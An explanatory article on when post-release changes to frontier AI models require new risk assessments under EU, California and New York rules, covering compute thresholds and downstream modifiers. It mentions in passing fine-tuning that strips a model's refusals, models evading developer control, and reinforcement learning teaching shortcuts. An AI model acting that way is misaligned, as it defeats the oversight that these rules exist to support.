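# When changes to a frontier AI model require a new risk assessment

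## What can change in a released model, and which rules ask for a new assessment?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers test them for dangerous abilities before release and keep changing them afterwards. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have written rules that apply after release. Depending on the rule, a change can require the developer to reassess the model's risks or publish a new report. It can also make a different company legally responsible.

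In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer releases a model in March after testing, among other things, how much it would help someone plan a cyberattack. In June, the developer trains it further by reinforcement learning, gives it internet access through a web browser and increases its thinking budget (the amount of reasoning it may do before it answers) tenfold. The model's name in the menu stays the same, but the March tests measured the model without any of these changes.

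### Changes to the weights, around the weights and to the safeguards

The core of a language model is its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer sets most of their values in one very large training run, called pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. All later training is called post-training.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it to improve programming and long chains of reasoning, and to teach a model to refuse certain requests. Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another, so that it gains part of the other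 model's ability at much lower cost. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, without further training. This makes the model cheaper to run and can slightly change its behaviour.

A developer can also make a product more capable without changing any of the model's weights. The simplest thing to change is the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Tools such as a browser or a program for running code let the model act outside the chat window. Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes or work with copies of itself. Inference compute is the computation the model uses while answering, and a larger thinking budget increases it. None of these changes add to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations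 (FLOP). Several of the legal thresholds below are based on training compute.

Safeguards and access can also change. Many developers run filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and they can loosen, replace or remove these filters. They can open a model to the public after a period with vetted testers, or publish its weights for download. Once they publish the weights, they can no longer withdraw the model or enforce the use of filters.

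Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) sorts changes to AI systems into much the same layers. The paper was written for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. It adds an organisational layer for cases where a company changes who supervises the system or monitors it after release. The layers overlap. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes both its weights and its safeguards, and Schnurr counts revised system prompts among the changes that can unlock new capabilities.

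### What an assessment measures, and how a change dates it

In a risk assessment, the developer picks the harms that matter, tests how far the model could contribute to each, and judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. On that basis, the developer releases the model, holds it back or adds protections.

Laws on the two sides of the Atlantic describe this work in different terms. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the EU rules, developers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that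 come with the capabilities of the most advanced models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) mentions cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among them.

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers a narrower category, "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. An update that made a model better at manipulating voters could therefore matter a good deal under the EU rules but fall outside California's definition.

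Each test result applies to a particular configuration of the model, whatever harms are on the list. Assessors distinguish the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do). In the June update, the extra reinforcement learning may alter both capabilities and propensities, since a model that learns to finish longer tasks may also learn to take shortcuts. The browser is an affordance, and it lets a model that could draft a fraudulent email in March look up people to send it to. The larger thinking budget increases what the model can do without changing its weights. The increase is probably greater in combination with the browser, because the model has time to search, fail and try again. Testing each change separately could miss this combined effect.

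Removing a filter does not invalidate the measurements of what the model can do, but any conclusion that relied on the filter to keep the risk acceptable no longer holds.

The risk from a component can change even when nobody modifies it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores on the ward to decide when to raise an alarm. A routine update makes the scoring more accurate. The unchanged ward system may now receive inputs outside the range in which its makers validated it, and its warnings may get worse. Similarly, the risk from a language model could change when outsiders write better scaffolding for it.

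Many changes, however, leave an assessment valid, such as correcting a date in the system prompt. Requiring full retesting for that correction would waste the time of the few people able to do the testing. A workable rule therefore needs a trigger that applies to the June update but not to the corrected date.

### The four instruments

**The AI Act and the Commission's guidelines.** The AI Act is an EU regulation that binds companies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider is the company or person that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. Only providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must assess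 and mitigate systemic risks, and a model is presumed to be in this class once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Only the Commission enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines, which can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Act does not settle when a modified model counts as a new one, or when the person or company that modified it becomes a provider. The European Commission gives its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so providers have good reason to follow them until a court disagrees.

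**The Code of Practice.** According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, independent experts submitted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to the Commission on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code, but they lose this benefit for any chapter they opt out of. Providers that don't sign must show compliance by other means and argue that those means are adequate. The safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, has the most detailed rules in the four instruments on when to update an assessment.

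California's **SB 53** has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", those who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties concerning catastrophic risk apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. These companies must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and the large ones must include summaries of their risk assessments. No official approves the model beforehand. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and is meant to produce evidence for later policy.

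**The RAISE Act.** New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its central section, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), follows SB 53 nearly word for word and, like SB 53, requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million are also the same, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must also register with the state by the day the law takes effect.

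A change can bring a model within the scope of these laws. Under SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and a model that was outside the Californian law on release becomes a frontier model. The EU threshold is also cumulative. Giving a model a browser or a larger thinking budget does not add to either total. The European Commission expects a provider whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP to track its compute throughout the model's life, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

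### Three separate questions

The rules address separately whether the changed model is a new model, who is responsible for it, and whether anyone has to redo the assessment or the report. A "no" to the first or last question does not settle the other two.

The Commission interprets "the same model" broadly. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and whatever the provider later builds on that run belongs to the same model. The June version in the example is therefore still the March model, so the provider's existing duties continue to apply to it. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess and mitigate that risk continuously.

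If a start-up, rather than the original developer, had carried out the June training on downloaded weights, the Commission would call the start-up a downstream modifier. The start-up would become the provider of the modified model only if its work significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Below that threshold, the start-up would normally have no provider's duties for the modified model, regardless of how the browser and the extra thinking time affected its risks.

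For models with systemic risk, the Commission describes both ongoing measures and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Code makes this more specific by setting out when developers should update an assessment. The California and New York statutes require a new report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of a model, but they do not define that term. Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

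Under EU law, the June update still counts as the same model from the same provider, but it may require a new assessment. Whether California requires a new transparency report depends in large part on what the developer has written about itself.

### Why the AI Act's "substantial modification" does not fit models

Point 23 of *Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which is the procedure for demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. High-risk systems include software for hiring, education or law enforcement. Under the European Commission's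 *Recital 128*, the changed system counts as a new system and should undergo a new conformity assessment.

The definition compares a changed system with the system as it was originally assessed. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that the vendor has had assessed only for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. The original assessment covered none of this, so the change is likely to be substantial. If the retailer had only retrained the system on the latest year of applications, the answer would depend on what the assessment had anticipated. A provider can also plan for a system to keep learning after release, as long as the learning stays within limits the provider set beforehand.

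A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose or initial conformity assessment against which to compare a change. Article 3(23) applies to AI systems, and a model is a component that others build into systems. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so a change can't depart from a single intended purpose. The model's provider never carries out a conformity assessment, because the Act sets out the duties for models in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems. Schnurr argues that general-purpose *systems*, such as chat assistants, generally lack an initial assessment that fixes their purpose. His argument applies at least as strongly to the models used in those systems.

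He also considers a chat assistant whose provider adds tools and planning, much like the June update. If it were installed across a company, it might start contributing to hiring decisions even though nobody had deployed it for hiring. The Act's rule on changes of purpose assumes that a person chose the new purpose, and Schnurr concludes that the rule fits this kind of system poorly.

The Act has no rule that a modification to a model is substantial whenever it takes the model outside what its developer's pre-release risk assessment covered. Legislators could have written such a rule for frontier models, using that assessment as the baseline. Models below the systemic-risk class, however, need no risk assessment of this kind. The rule would have been close to the older one in EU product law from which Article 3(23) descends. As Schnurr condenses the Commission's "Blue Guide" to product rules,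 a change is substantial if it takes a product beyond its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and calls for new protective measures.

The definition does affect model developers indirectly. When a vendor replaces the model inside a hiring tool with a newer version, the tool may need a new conformity assessment even if the model's provider has no such duty. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, Xinhua reports.

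In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission cites a product-law idea from the Blue Guide, that important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product. The Commission uses this idea to explain why some, but not all, modifications turn a downstream modifier into a provider. It does not apply the idea to changes that providers make to their own models.

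## When does EU law treat a changed model as a new one?

Whether EU law treats a changed model as a new one depends on who changes it. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model changed by its original provider is still the same model, however large the change (paragraphs 22 to 24). If another company changes it, the result can be a new model with a new provider, but only if the change is significant (paragraphs 60 to 71). Recital 97 of the AI Act notes that companies can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but does not specify when that happens.

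The 2025 text of the guidelines still appears to be current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, dates the guidelines once to 28 April 2026 and once to 18 July 2026, but the rules it summarises are those of the 2025 text. The official publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025. Some cross-references in the guidelines give paragraph numbers that are three too low. The one-third criterion is in paragraph 63, not 60, and the definition of training compute is in paragraph 118, not 115.

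### Changes by the original provider

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, not any smaller experimental runs before it. Whatever the provider, or a contractor on its behalf, later builds on that run is part of the same lifecycle. The Commission takes this approach because developers distil, quantise and merge weights in overlapping steps, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

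Under EU law, a model remains the same model however much training its provider adds after pre-training. If a provider uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning over the following year, it has doubled the training compute, and the model may be able to do things it could not do at release, but it is still the same model. The product name makes no difference either. The provider can sell the further-trained model under a new version number without creating a new model, while a fresh pre-training run starts a new model even if the product name stays the same.

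The rule is harder to apply to a model built from more than one earlier model. If a provider merges the weights of two models that each had their own pre-training run, the Commission does not say which model's lifecycle the merged model belongs to. Distillation is also unclear, because training a small model from scratch on a larger one's answers could count as the small model's own large pre-training run. The Commission mentions distillation as one reason for its broad reading of "model", which suggests that it would often treat the small model as part of the larger one's lifecycle, but it gives no example.

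The provider's duties continue as the model changes. The provider must keep two sets of technical documentation up to date, one for the authorities and one for companies that build on the model. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess its risks continuously. One copyright policy can cover all of the provider's models. The provider must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, specifies in a template when to update the summary.

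The count of training compute does not restart when a model changes. The Commission expects providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's life and, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A provider might still cite Recital 111 of the AI Act to leave out training after release, because it describes the cumulative total as computation spent on improving a model "prior to deployment".

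Changes to a model can matter even if they add no training compute. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it is nevertheless not among the most advanced models. If the European Commission accepts the argument, the model is no longer classified as having systemic risk, but the provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind that decision change substantially. The Commission strongly advises providers to support such arguments with any other relevant information, such as the model's expected tool use and its context length (how much text it can take in at once). Adding a browser could therefore oblige this provider to notify again. In its answers on AI agents, the Commission also explains that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it considers designating a model as one with systemic risk.

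### What the April 2025 draft would have done

The Commission had considered a stricter rule for providers. Three months before the final guidelines, it sought comments on a working document, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, which distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". A new large pre-training run would always have produced a distinct model, as would a sufficiently large modification by the same company. A smaller modification would have produced a version. For the duties that apply to all providers, the threshold for modifications was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 at which the AI Office then proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose. For the systemic-risk duties, it was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, and the AI Office would have presumed that a modification above that amount significantly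 changed the systemic risk.

Under the draft, the provider that doubled its training compute would have created a distinct model early in its year of reinforcement learning, after using about 3 × 10^24 of the 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That model would have needed its own documentation, published training summary and systemic-risk assessment. Even a new version of an existing model could have required a new assessment, in circumstances that the AI Office left to the Code.

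The Commission dropped the compute threshold for a provider's own changes. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, points out that the test now applies only to downstream actors. This spares the AI Office arguments about whether a product is a model or a version, but it also removes the fixed point at which a provider would have had to assess the model separately. Under the final guidelines, the provider has a continuous duty, with no set amount of further training that requires it to start again.

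### Models that were on the market before August 2025

For now, the lifecycle rule matters most to older models. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the European Commission says this deadline covers a model's entire lifecycle. If a provider released a model in June 2025 and has kept training it, the later versions are legally the same model, so the provider seems to have until August 2027 for all of them. A competitor that released a model from a new pre-training run in September 2025 had to comply from the start. The AI Office can now enforce the rules against models like the competitor's. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

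The draft would probably have been stricter. If the provider of the June 2025 model had added more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, the result would have counted as a distinct model, and the AI Office could have treated its release as a new placing on the market, with duties that applied immediately.

According to Mayer Brown, the rules for high-risk AI systems cover a system already in service only if its design changes significantly after they start to apply. An older general-purpose model, by contrast, is exempt only until a fixed date, whatever its provider does. The 2026 amendments that postponed the high-risk rules seem to have left this date alone, since Mayer Brown still gives it as 2 August 2027.

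The Commission does not require providers to retrain a model by then, or make it unlearn data, where this is impossible for actions already taken, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify any such case in the copyright policy and the training summary.

The rules are less clear when another company modifies an older model. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) ask in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* how such a company can meet a provider's duties when the original provider may not have to comply until August 2027. If the modification is significant, the company has placed a new model on the market after August 2025, so it would apparently have to comply at once. It would then have to document a change to a model that might not have its own documentation yet. The Commission's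 guidelines do not address this case.

### When another company makes the change

A downstream modifier becomes the provider if they significantly change any one of the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because this is hard to measure, the European Commission adds an "indicative criterion", which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

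The Commission has described the one-third compute criterion in two ways. In the guidelines, it is an indication, and the Commission insists on case-by-case assessment. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. The difference matters for modifications that use little compute but have large effects. For example, a company that used a small amount of fine-tuning to remove a model's trained refusals might significantly change the systemic risk. That company could count as a provider under the guidelines, but hardly under the FAQ. The guidelines should carry more weight because they are the Commission's formal statement of how it will enforce the Act, but a modifier in a dispute would cite the FAQ.

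In another, later set of answers, the AI Office explains that obligations may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. This again suggests that compute is not the only factor.

Two companies that only built around existing models concluded that they were not the models' providers. Endal and colleagues, who work in AI compliance, describe an IT firm that sells a platform of chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The firm changed the prompts and connected the model to customers' documents, but decided that this did not change the model's risk enough to make the firm a model provider. Unique AI, a Swiss company, builds agents for banks and insurers by chaining prompts and letting the model query databases. It classified itself as a distributor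 after getting a law firm's opinion, and left the model duties with the upstream providers. Both are the companies' own conclusions. They are consistent with the Commission's guidelines, which describe modification as typically involving training on additional data. However, the Commission never states that adding tools or scaffolding cannot be a modification.

Endal and colleagues also cite a classification by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who draw the boundary differently. They regard fine-tuning, distillation, changes to a model's core architecture and jailbreaking through manipulation of its parameters as substantial changes, because these can alter the model's behaviour or risk profile. By their classification, a company could make a substantial change with very little compute.

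### Why a third, and why a third of the original?

The European Commission expects a model modified with this much compute to differ significantly from the original, and it gives a reason for each group of duties. The modifier should document a significant change in the model's properties because it may matter to authorities and to companies that build on the model. A copyright policy and a training summary are justified because so much training probably also involves a lot of new data. For models with systemic risk, the Commission considers that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the modification's effect in its own risk assessment. The Commission concedes elsewhere in the guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

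In the April 2025 draft, the line for modifiers was the same absolute amount for every model, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties where the original had systemic risk. The Commission now uses a proportion because the same modification costs more on a larger model. For some large language models, it approximates training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. The same training on a model with 400 billion parameters takes 2.4 × 10^22, or 400 times as much. A fixed threshold would treat these two pieces of work very differently.

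With a proportional threshold, the number of parameters cancels out. A company that continues to train all the weights of such a model reaches one third when it has used a third as many tokens as the original provider. If the original provider used 15 trillion tokens, the line is 5 trillion. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few thousand or a few million examples comes nowhere near that. (Reinforcement learning does not fit this shortcut, because the model also spends compute on generating its attempts.)

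The Commission says it wants to treat models equally regardless of size and not to discourage work on small ones. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It calls the criterion primarily forward-looking and may change it as the technology and the market develop. In the draft, the AI Office had assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk.

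### What counts as training compute

The Commission counts compute in two ways, set out in Annex A.1. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. It uses the broader cumulative total for a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class.

The cumulative total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards most of it. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges existing weights or starts from them, it must also count the compute used to train them.

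Developers need not count the following:

- evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing)
- failed experiments that taught only the researchers something
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- the training of the parent model in distillation

The last exclusion lets a company transfer much of an expensive model's ability to a small one while counting only a small part of the compute used to produce that ability.

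The AI Office expressly excluded scaffolding from the count in the draft. The Commission left that sentence out of the final text, but its definition still excludes scaffolding, because scaffolding involves no training.

Developers can estimate their compute from the formula above or from their hardware. For the hardware method, they multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed used. For example, 1,000 chips running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second (about the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100), perform about 10^24 FLOP.

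The estimate must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate to within 30%, and the provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. In the draft, the AI Office was stricter about shortcuts and accepted only approximations that changed the result by less than 5%.

### Working the numbers

If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute, for example because the provider keeps it secret, and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of a legal threshold instead of a third of that figure. The legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it generates language, or images or video from text.

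| Training compute of the original (FLOP) | Line for the modifier if it knows the figure | Line if it neither knows nor can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24, without systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 5 × 10^25, with systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^26, with systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has used 10% of the original compute. If the company knows the original figure, its modification is far below the threshold. If it has no way of finding out, the same modification exceeds the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the criterion points towards treating the company as a provider with systemic-risk duties. For the model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, not knowing the figure lowers the threshold by a factor of about 90.

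The company can't choose its threshold simply by claiming not to know the original model's training compute, and it would rarely want to, because the fallback threshold is nearly always stricter. Anyone who downloads published weights can count the parameters, and if the developer has also disclosed the number of training tokens, the formula gives a usable estimate of the compute. A customer fine-tuning a closed model may have neither number. The original provider can therefore affect its customers' legal position by choosing whether to disclose its training compute.

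The 30% margin of error can make it unclear whether a modification crosses the one-third threshold. If the original provider estimates 5 × 10^25 FLOP for its model and the modifier estimates 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for its own work, the modification appears to use 30% of the original compute, just below a third. But if each estimate is off by up to the permitted 30%, the true share could be anywhere between 16% and 56%. The Commission does not explain how it would treat such a case.

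### A total above 10^25 with a modification below one third

The case is harder when the original model is just below the systemic-risk threshold. If a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company downloads the weights and adds 1.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But the modification used only a sixth of the original compute, less than the one-third criterion requires.

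If the original provider had done this extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. Under the AI Office's draft guidelines, a downstream company that did the training would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original and extra training compute together exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the company knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original amount. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the risks, since the original provider had no duty to do so. The final guidelines do not include this rule.

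The final text supports two readings. Under the first, nobody has systemic-risk duties. Only providers must notify, and the downstream company would become a provider only by making a significant change. Its change does not meet the indicator for that. The European Commission deals separately with modifiers of models that already had systemic risk, but the original model here did not have it. The original provider has no systemic-risk duties either, because it never crossed the threshold.

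The second reading starts from the model, because the Act's presumption depends on the compute used to train it, regardless of who paid for that compute. Under paragraph 121 of the guidelines, a developer that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them, so the modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^25. Moving a model into the systemic-risk class is also arguably a significant change in systemic risk, which would be enough under paragraph 62 even if the one-third criterion were not met.

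The guidelines therefore explain how to add up the compute but not whether the downstream company is responsible for the total. The second reading fits the Act's purpose better, because under the first, nobody has to assess the systemic risks of a model that the law presumes to be among the most advanced. The first reading is more consistent with the FAQ and with the Commission's deletion of the draft condition, though the Commission may have deleted that condition because it thought paragraph 121 was enough. The Commission can also designate an individual model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it would still have to decide who the provider was.

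### The duties of a modifier that becomes a provider

If the modified model has no systemic risk, the new provider's duties extend only to the modification. The provider must document what it changed and the data it added, and its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the data used for the modification. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the provider publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, and does not charge for the model, it doesn't need the technical documentation or the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

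The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the one-third criterion or learning that it will. It must state its compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated this. It files the notification through EU SEND, a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. From then on, it has the same duties as any other provider of a model with systemic risk.

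The new provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, for instance by showing that the modification left the model well behind the most advanced ones. The provider must prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

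The final guidelines are less clear than the draft about whether a modifier with systemic-risk duties must assess the whole model or only the change. In the draft, the AI Office stated that the modifier must carry out the risk assessment "anew for the modified model", using whatever information about the original was available. The Commission did not keep that sentence. Under recital 109 of the Act, a modifier's duties should be limited to the modification, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this limit without any exception for systemic risk. In the guidelines, however, the Commission spells out the limit only for documentation, copyright and the training summary. It then requires the modifier of a systemic-risk model to comply with the systemic-risk obligations because the original provider could not have foreseen the change. An assessment confined to the added training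 would also be of little use, since any harm would come from the whole model. The modifier should therefore expect to assess the whole model, even though the final text no longer contains an explicit requirement to do so.

### Who answers for smaller modifications?

Most modifications fall below the threshold, and the Commission does not say who must make sure that the modified model complies in those cases. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm analysis, infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. The Commission's reasoning lends this some support, because it excuses the original provider from foreseeing the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the provider should take smaller, foreseeable ones into account. For a provider about to publish the weights of a systemic-risk model, that would include the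 likelihood that someone will fine-tune away the model's refusals.

Based on the Blue Guide, Orrick sees an exception where the modifier markets the model under its own name. This is doubtful, because the Commission states that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change is significant. However, a company becomes the provider even without modifying the model if it builds the model into a product sold in the EU and the developer has clearly excluded that market.

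The original provider may know little about how its customers have changed the model, because the Act does not require modifiers to report back. Orrick suggests that providers get this information through contracts that include reporting duties, audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and compensation for fines. It also advises modifiers to keep a running total of the compute they use, since the Commission has not said whether successive small modifications are counted together.

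Contracts of this kind work poorly for open models. Under the guidelines, a licence that restricts modification is not free and open-source, so the provider would lose the exemptions from technical documentation and from appointing a representative. The Commission permits only proportionate, safety-oriented limits on use. Providers of models with systemic risk never have those exemptions, so they would not lose them by restricting modification. But once the weights are public, the provider still has no practical way of finding out who has modified them.

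When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, either the customer or the developer might count as the modifier. For example, a bank might upload examples of good answers while the developer runs the training on its own computers and keeps the weights. The European Commission leaves this to a case-by-case assessment and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the bank's version is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer's continuing duties apply to it. If the bank counts as the modifier, the one-third criterion applies, and the bank's fine-tuning would almost certainly fall below it.

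## Does training compute show how much a model's risks have changed?

Training compute is a poor measure of how much a modification has changed a model's risks. Modifications that use a very large amount of compute probably change a model substantially. The European Commission assumes this in setting its criterion for downstream modifiers at a third of the original training compute. But developers have also produced large changes with a few per cent of the original compute, or much less, and giving a model better tools or more time to think uses no training compute. Researchers have proposed measuring the change in behaviour directly, or judging modifications by their type and likely consequences. Either approach should track risk more closely, but would take more work to apply.

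### The case for a compute threshold

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can apply it without testing the model. A company that has booked its chips knows roughly how much compute a training run will use, so it can tell before training whether the work would make it a provider. A regulator can check the calculation against the number of chips and the running time. A dispute about whether a model had become "significantly" more capable would be much harder to settle, since each side could choose the benchmarks and prompts that suited it.

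Scaling laws also give a general reason to expect compute and capability to rise together. They describe the regular relationship between a model's performance and its training compute, data and parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, trace compute thresholds to these laws and call such thresholds simple and clean, though imprecise. The European Commission adds an economic argument in its FAQ, that a high threshold leaves most companies that fine-tune or adapt a model free of a provider's duties.

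Some evidence supports the premise that small modifications make small differences. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that fine-tuning improved language models' general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, only once it used 14.4% of the original training compute. They recommended that US rules count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of that compute, less than half the Commission's fraction. However, the fine-tuned models they show are mostly from an earlier period, when developers used fine-tuning largely to teach models to follow instructions. Even then, fine-tuning could have a large effect on narrow tasks. For example, they show that Google's Minerva model improved at mathematics after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute.

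Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The criterion relies on a slightly different relationship, between the size of a later modification and the size of the change it causes. That relationship depends on the training method, the data and what the model could already do.

### Reinforcement learning at about 5% of the original compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published enough figures to work out the share for its reasoning model R1. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pre-trained on web pages and e-books. It then produced R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning alone, using problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check.

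For each problem, the model generated 16 answers and a program gave each one a reward. The training method then compared each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps with 32 problems each, so the model produced about 5.3 million answers.

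R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek trained the model on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. It then trained R1, a model from the same base with more readable output, on the same number of chips for about 80 hours, and used 5,000 chip-hours to create fine-tuning data. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also gives the original model's training compute in chip-hours.

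| Work | H800 chip-hours | Share of V3's full training |
|---|---|---|
| V3, full training | 2,788,000 | 100% |
| R1-Zero | about 101,000 | 3.6% |
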